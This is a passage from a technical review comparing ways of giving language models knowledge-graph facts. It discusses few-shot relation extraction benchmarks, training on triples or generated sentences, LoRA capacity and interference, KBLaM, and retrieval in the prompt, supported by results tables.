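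F1 depends heavily on how many of the test sentences state a target relation, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a model correctly labels 80% of the sentences that state a target relation and wrongly assigns a relation to 5% of the others. If 500 of 1,000 sentences state a target relation, the model gets 400 right answers and 25 false alarms, for an F1 of 86%. If only 25 do, it gets 20 right answers and about 49 false alarms, and F1 drops to 43%, although the model is no worse.

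The best model in the paper builds on BERT's base version and learns 20 vectors that stand for "none of these". It gives that answer when a sentence is closer to one of them than to any relation's examples. The table shows its F1:

| Test | 1 example | 5 examples |
|---|---|---|
| FewRel 2.0, half "none of these" | 75.2 | 80.1 |
| Few-shot TACRED | 12.4 | 30.0 |

Raising the share of "none of these" answers in FewRel 2.0 to 97.5% closed 33 points of the 63-point gap with one example, and 35 points of the 50-point gap with five. The smaller training set explained much less of the gap: 5 points with one example and 1.5 points with five.

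Pronouns and ordinary nouns may add to the difficulty. With five examples, the model scored 33.5 on sentences whose entities were all names and 18.7 on a mixture that included words such as "she". With one example, it scored lower on the names-only sentences (6.7) than on the mixture (9.0), so the effect is not certain. If it is real, it would matter for injection, because a knowledge graph has no entry for a pronoun such as "he", even when the pronoun refers to someone in the graph, such as Tim Cook.

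Sabo and colleagues examined 50 cases in which the model had chosen a wrong relation, and in all of them the entity types in the new sentence matched those in the chosen example. For instance, the model had confused a city of death with a state of residence. Much of what injection adds on older tests seems to be knowledge of entity types, which would not have prevented these mistakes.

They did not test any model with injected triples. KEPLER's gain on the ordinary TACRED test, where about 80% of sentences are labelled "no relation", gives some reason to expect that it doesn't just produce more false alarms. But KEPLER learned when to answer "no relation" from thousands of labelled examples.

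### Relations with the same entity types

In *Towards Realistic Few-Shot Relation Extraction*, Brody, Wu and Benton (2021) looked at individual relations instead of the average. They gave a model five examples of one relation and had it rank 800 FewRel sentences, 50 for each of 16 relations, by similarity to the examples. The score is the share of the top 50 sentences that state that relation.

RoBERTa-base scored 95.2% accuracy in the ordinary 5-way 5-shot test. In the ranking test, it scored 99.4% for the relation between a star and its constellation but only 50.8% for "spouse", where 41.2% of its top results were sentences about mothers. On TACRED, more than a third of its results for dates of death were dates of birth. A person can easily tell the relations in each pair apart, but both relations connect the same types of entities.

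FewRel's training data contain few such pairs, so a model can do well in training by using entity types alone. Brody and colleagues added TACRED's relations about people to the training data, then tested on its relations about organisations. The score rose from 59.6% to 84.4% for the relation between an organisation and its headquarters' city, and from 68.2% to 92.4% for the one with its state or province. The harder training examples made the model rely more on the wording of the sentence, without a knowledge graph.

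Their experiments include LUKE, which learns entity embeddings but uses no triples. Its base version scored 95.1% on the ordinary test, within a tenth of a point of RoBERTa. The table of individual relations covers only BERT, SpanBERT and RoBERTa, so it doesn't show whether entity embeddings help distinguish spouses from mothers. KEPLER might do better because its training gives "mother" and "spouse" different vectors, but this is a guess.

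### Later datasets and large language models

In a paper with the same main title, Alam, Islam and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Realistic Few-Shot Relation Extraction*, extended the approach of Sabo and colleagues to two more datasets, one from the New York Times and one from Wikipedia with Wikidata labels. They tested six methods, none with injected knowledge. They also included a baseline that ignores the text and picks an example whose entity types match. The table shows F1:

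| Dataset | Types only, 1 example | Best method, 1 example | Types only, 5 examples | Best method, 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACRED | 10.7 | 24.8 | 10.7 | 34.6 |
| New York Times | 18.0 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 22.3 |
| Wikidata | 4.6 | 9.7 | 4.4 | 19.8 |

No method was best in every setting. On the New York Times data with one example, only one of the six methods beat the types-only baseline. A program labelled the two new datasets by matching sentences with a knowledge graph, and it marked facts missing from the graph as "none of these", so some of the apparent errors may be correct answers.

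Alam and colleagues attribute the low Wikidata scores mainly to rare entities, which make up about half the entities in that dataset. If they are right, the dataset would be a natural test for knowledge injection. Researchers would also need to guard against leakage, since the dataset's labels come from the graph that KEPLER and CoLAKE train on.

They also tested GPT-4, a large language model from 2023, on 30 sentences per setting, giving it descriptions of the relations but no examples. On TACRED it found every stated relation but often chose one when none applied. Its F1 was 67 on one set of 30 sentences and 43 on the other, and since the method was the same, the difference comes from the choice of sentences. One of the smaller models scored 66.7 on the first set and 24.8 on the full test. Samples this small can't establish how good GPT-4 was, let alone the much stronger models of 2026.

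Researchers were still using FewRel and TACRED in 2025. *Few-shot Continual Relation Extraction via Open Information Extraction* (2025) trains a model on eight groups of relations, one after another, with only five examples of each relation after the first group. It leaves out TACRED's "no relation" sentences, which removes most of the difficulty that Sabo and colleagues identified. However, it adds an "undetermined relation" class for entity pairs that fit no other label.

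## Is it better to train a model on triples or to supply them in the prompt?

Supplying triples in the prompt usually works better for rare facts and facts that change. A program can put a corrected triple into the next prompt, while training has to repeat a fact many times and can damage the model's existing knowledge. The main exception is a model trained on questions about the same events as the test. Prompting fails when the lookup returns the wrong triples. Most recent comparisons of the two methods use ordinary text instead of triples.

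### One changed fact

Suppose Jane Roe succeeds John Smith as chief executive of Acme, and an editor replaces (Acme, chief executive, John Smith) in the graph with (Acme, chief executive, Jane Roe).

To train the model on the new triple, a program turns it into training examples and updates the weights until the model answers "Jane Roe". These examples have to outweigh the old training text, which still names John Smith. Supplying the triple in the prompt leaves the weights unchanged. When someone asks who runs Acme, a program looks up the company and puts the current triple before the question.

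Real knowledge graphs change constantly. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) compared versions of Wikidata from February to July 2024 and turned the new and changed triples into 506,035 questions. The language models they tested failed on about 82% of these questions.

### Turning triples into training text

Agarwal, Ge and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Graph Based Synthetic Corpus Generation for Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model Pre-training*, wrote out English Wikidata as sentences, the KELM corpus. They did this in four steps:

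1. A program matched triples with sentences from the opening section of each entity's Wikipedia page. It found a sentence for 16 million of the 45 million triples.
2. The team fine-tuned Google's T5 to write the sentence from the triples. T5 also learned to add facts that such sentences usually contain. Given only the dates of birth and death of Neff Maiava, an American wrestler, it called him an Albanian actor.
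3. A little further training on a small, clean dataset, whose sentences state exactly what the triples state, reduced these inventions.
4. T5 then wrote one sentence for each group of up to five triples with the same head. A BERT model scored how well each sentence matched its triples, and the team dropped the worst 1%.

The result was about 18 million sentences. Human raters scored a sample 4.36 out of 5 for faithfulness to the triples. Despite the paper's title, its experiments have a model retrieve the sentences as documents rather than memorise them.

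Moiseev, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *SKILL*, did train models on them, and also tried raw triples. T5 received an input such as "Pulp Fiction, award received" followed by a gap, and had to produce "Palme d'Or". Half of the training data was ordinary web text, to protect the model's language ability. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers from the largest version, with 11 billion parameters, after fine-tuning on each set of questions:

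| Further training | FreebaseQA | WikiHop | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 24.8 | 42.2 | 32.3 |
| Web text | 44.1 | 22.2 | 41.0 | 31.1 |
| Web text and raw triples | 47.3 | 27.7 | 43.5 | 32.7 |
| Web text and KELM sentences | 45.9 | 26.3 | 43.0 | 32.6 |

Training on raw triples worked at least as well as training on sentences, so the elaborate conversion seems unnecessary for training. Models trained on triples beat the continued-training baseline by 1.7 to 5.4 points, but beat the released model by only 0.5 to 2.9. As with KEPLER, part of the lead over the baseline only offsets harm done by the extra text. The gains were larger on FreebaseQA and WikiHop, where Wikidata can answer most of the questions directly. Moiseev and colleagues found no significant improvement on the other two datasets, whose questions people wrote without reference to the graph.

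In a second experiment, a T5 model with about 800 million parameters trained on a graph of 134,741 film triples for about 380 epochs. Its score rose from 24.5 to 71.5 on one-hop questions, but only from 32.7 to 33.6 on two-hop questions and from 42.3 to 43.4 on three-hop questions. Misra and colleagues later found the same pattern.

*Common Corpus* (2025), a large collection of training text, includes the whole of Wikidata in 300 languages. The triples appear as bare strings, such as "Franz Liszt country of citizenship Kingdom of Hungary", which should be good enough for training if the SKILL result holds for newer models.

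### How much does training store, and what does it damage?

In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch on triples alone, so that they knew exactly which facts each model had seen. The models needed to see each triple at least 20 times, once per pass over the data, to get close to their lowest error rate. Even then, the largest model, with 1.6 billion parameters, gave wrong answers for about 5% of the facts in a training set of roughly 6.5 million triples.

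Always choosing the most likely next token cut the errors to about 1.5%. But many questions have several right answers, such as who wrote a paper, and the model then produced fewer of them. Adding more triples raised the error rate for a model of fixed size. Longer training reduced errors on the facts the model had seen but eventually increased them on unseen ones.

Hron and colleagues conclude that achieving low error rates requires models about ten times larger than usually recommended for that amount of data, and they suggest retrieval as an alternative that may need less compute. Their setting is harder than ordinary pretraining, where a well-known fact appears many times in different words, but it better represents rare facts, which may appear only once.

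Few users can train a large model from scratch, so most updates use LoRA. It freezes each weight matrix W and learns a small correction:

W′ = W + B A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row, so training the correction involves learning only 8,192 numbers. The original weights stay fixed during this training, as in K-Adapter. Unlike in K-Adapter, however, the correction changes the output of every layer it is applied to, so it can disrupt old knowledge.

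Pletenev and colleagues (2025) measured this disturbance in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*. They made 21,036 questions from the triples of DBpedia, a graph extracted from Wikipedia, and sorted them by whether the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 always, sometimes or never answered them correctly. They then trained rank-1 adapters on 1 to 3,000 facts that the model didn't know.

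The adapters learned up to 500 facts almost perfectly, and 98% of 3,000. But after training on just 100 new facts, the model never gave the right answer to 314 of the 2,732 questions it had always answered correctly before. After training on 500 new facts, each accompanied by one familiar fact, the number was 802, or 29%.

The original model had declined to answer about 15% of the questions, but most of the trained versions almost never declined. Training on very few facts could also make the model repeat one answer excessively. After training on ten new facts, it answered "Alençon" 9,393 times. Scores also fell on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Mixing in familiar facts or rewordings of the new ones reduced some of these effects and worsened others.

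The adapters were probably far from full. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained adapters on random strings, which a model can only memorise, and found that they store 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter. A rank-1 adapter on a model with 1.5 billion parameters held about 2.3 million bits. Picking one entity out of Wikidata5M's 4.6 million takes about 22 bits, so 3,000 facts need about 66,000 bits. Facts are not random strings, but the size of the gap suggests that the practical limit is interference with old knowledge rather than lack of space.

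### KBLaM: triples as vectors beside the prompt

*KBLaM* (Wang, Isazawa and colleagues, 2024) describes a method between the two. Like prompting, it leaves the language model's weights unchanged, but it supplies triples as vectors instead of words. In our example, a separate text encoder turns "The chief executive of Acme" into one vector and "Jane Roe" into another. Small learned matrices then convert these into a key k̃ and a value ṽ for each attention layer. The model uses the key to find the triple and the value to get its content.

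With M triples, the attention output for the n-th token of the prompt is

yₙ = (Σₘ e^(qₙ′·k̃ₘ/√D) ṽₘ + Σᵢ e^(qₙ·kᵢ/√D) vᵢ) / (Σₘ e^(qₙ′·k̃ₘ/√D) + Σᵢ e^(qₙ·kᵢ/√D))

The sums over m cover the triples, and the sums over i cover the prompt up to token n. The vector q is the token's query for the prompt, q′ is its query for the triples, and D is their dimension. Without triples, the formula reduces to ordinary attention. To keep a large collection of triples from outweighing the question, KBLaM multiplies each triple's exponential by 100/M, or 0.01 for 10,000 triples.

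K-BERT also restricts attention to keep facts apart, but in a different way:

| | K-BERT | KBLaM |
|---|---|---|
| Triples supplied | Those whose head the sentence names | The whole collection |
| Form of a triple | Words | A key and a value vector in each layer |
| Tokens outside the triple that can attend to it | Only the name it belongs to | Every token of the prompt |
| What the triple can attend to | Its own words and that name | Nothing |

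KBLaM's triples don't take in information from the prompt or from each other, so the unwanted mixing between K-BERT's branches can't occur. Adding triples also increases computation more slowly than it would if they were written into the prompt. With 10,000 triples and a 20-token question, a KBLaM layer computes about 200,000 attention scores. Writing the same triples into the prompt at ten tokens each would require about 10 billion if every pair of tokens needs a score.

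On one GPU, KBLaM gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 access to more than 10,000 triples, whereas memory limited the same model to about 200 triples in the prompt. On invented facts like those used to train the small matrices, the model answered about as well with KBLaM as with triples in the prompt. Its answers with KBLaM were worse on facts from the emails of the energy company Enron, though still better than without any facts.

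If Acme appoints a new chief executive, KBLaM needs only a single value vector replaced. But a vector of fixed length may not preserve exact wording, and Wang and colleagues list exact names and numbers as a weakness, so KBLaM may get an answer like "Jane Roe" wrong. They also leave training on multi-hop questions to future work.

### Finding triples and writing them into the prompt

Supplying triples in the prompt usually begins with entity linking, which matches an entity mentioned in the question to its entry in the graph. A program then collects triples around that entity, often ranks them, and writes the best ones as text, for example "Acme chief executive Jane Roe". The prompt also includes an instruction on how to use them. If the question is where Acme's chief executive was born, the program also has to follow the path from Acme to Jane Roe and then to her birthplace.

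Agarwal and colleagues compared triples with ordinary text as material for retrieval. They used REALM, a model from 2020 that looks up documents before it answers, and changed only the documents. The scores are shares of exactly correct answers:

| Documents | Natural Questions | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 38.8 | 40.8 |
| Raw triples | 21.1 | 42.5 |
| KELM sentences | 22.6 | 41.2 |
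| Wikipedia and raw triples | 40.3 | 42.9 |
| Wikipedia and KELM sentences | 41.5 | 43.9 |

Triples alone did far worse than Wikipedia on Natural Questions, where many of the questions are Google searches for things a graph doesn't record. They did slightly better than Wikipedia on WebQuestions, which is based on a knowledge graph. Using both sources worked best. But REALM's original paper reports 40.4 on Natural Questions with Wikipedia alone, so the real gain from adding triples may be about one point on that dataset.

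Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, tested what happens when some or all of the 50 triples in a prompt are irrelevant. The experiments used 125 questions about Wikidata and six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The score is F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 1.

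Canedo first kept the triples that lead to the answer and replaced all the others with triples from an unrelated question. Across four of the models, the score went from 0.579 to 0.583, so the irrelevant triples did no measurable harm. When all 50 triples came from another question, the result depended on the instruction:

| Triples in the prompt | "Use only the provided facts" | May also use its own knowledge |
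|---|---|---|
| Right ones | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| From another question | 0.005 | 0.231 |

This is almost the reverse of the results for BERT-scale models, where random triples often did as well as matching ones because the sentence usually contained the information the model needed. Here that information has to come from the triples, so a retriever should make sure to include the right ones, even if it also brings in some irrelevant ones.

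The 0.231 comes almost entirely from the models' memory. With the wrong triples, they scored 0.551 on questions they could already answer without a graph and 0.006 on the rest. No model has memorised a company's private data, so after a failed lookup a model would score close to zero on questions about it.

Canedo built the sets of triples from the known path to each answer, so the experiment used no real retriever. On average, nearly half of the triples in each prompt belonged to that path. The wrong triples were unrelated to the question, so the experiment did not test triples that are plausible but false. An outdated triple that still lists John Smith as Acme's chief executive is a different danger, because it looks like a perfect answer. In an earlier experiment that Canedo cites, triples chosen to mislead cut the F1 of a graph-based question-answering system from 70% to 38%.

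### Direct comparisons

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, compared the routes on events from 2024, which their models' training data didn't cover. The models have 7 billion parameters, and each question has four possible answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Model | Original | Trained on the text | Text in the prompt | Trained on questions |
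|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 27.6 | 32.0 | 65.4 | 81.3 |
| Llama 2 | 27.8 | 32.9 | 67.2 | 83.2 |
| Llama 2, instruction-tuned | 32.6 | 39.2 | 75.3 | 88.4 |

Further training on the articles barely helped, while putting retrieved passages in the prompt more than doubled every score. The training may have helped so little partly because Yang and colleagues placed their LoRA adapters in the attention layers. Tan and colleagues found that such adapters store less than adapters of the same size in the other layers, and on one model less than a quarter as much. But the version trained on questions used the same kind of adapter, so where the adapters were placed can't be the whole explanation.

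That version had the best scores, but it also had the easiest test. One language model wrote its training questions and another wrote the test questions, both from the same short passages, so many test questions probably ask about facts covered in the training questions. Training on such questions is useful if one knows in advance what people will ask, but it requires new questions and more training after every change.

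*Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports a closer comparison, in which a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters receives documents through its weights, its prompt or both. PopQA has many questions about little-known entities, and the other two sets require several facts per question:

| Documents supplied through | PopQA | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
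|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.7 | 16.0 | 21.0 |
| Weights | 23.3 | 21.0 | 23.7 |
| Prompt | 48.7 | 30.3 | 21.0 |
| Both | 48.7 | 31.0 | 22.0 |

On PopQA, supplying triples in the prompt improves performance three times as much as training the model on them, and doing both brings no further improvement. This is the clearest evidence that supplying triples in the prompt works better for rare facts, though it comes from a very small model.

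For multi-step questions, supplying triples in the prompt helps a great deal on HotpotQA but not on 2WikiMultihopQA. On 2WikiMultihopQA, it raised the score on questions that chain facts from 3.7 to 8.3 but lowered the score on questions that compare two things from 43 to 30. The prompt can at least give the model all the necessary facts, whereas training on single triples hardly helped with chaining in any of the experiments.

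In Canedo's experiment, scores fell from 0.82 on one-hop questions to 0.57 on two-hop and 0.31 on three-hop questions. But the three-hop questions come from a different dataset, and the triples supplied for it contained the answer to only 16 of its 43 questions. The decline is therefore weak evidence of how well the models chain facts they are given.

Which approach uses fewer resources depends on how often the facts change and how many questions people ask between changes. Fifty triples take up about 644 tokens as plain words, or 2,383 in N-Triples, a standard graph format, and the model has to process them for every question. Training the model on the triples avoids this, but each round of changes requires more training and a check for damage to the model. If the graph doesn't exist yet, the prompt approach also requires building it. *Position*, a review of how graphs can help language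 models, cites a case in which GPT-4 took 281 minutes to turn a million tokens of text into a graph. None of these studies compares the total resources both approaches use over a period of real use.

The questions by Thede and colleagues would suit a fuller test because some of them combine two changed triples, such as which product a podcast is named after and who makes that product. Thede and colleagues found that retrieval, or repeated fine-tuning with the resulting models merged, can beat specialised methods for editing single facts in a model's weights. They also warn that retrieval takes a lot of computation and is weak on multi-hop questions. A decisive comparison would give a current large model the same changed triples through training and in the prompt, and would include outdated triples in the graph.
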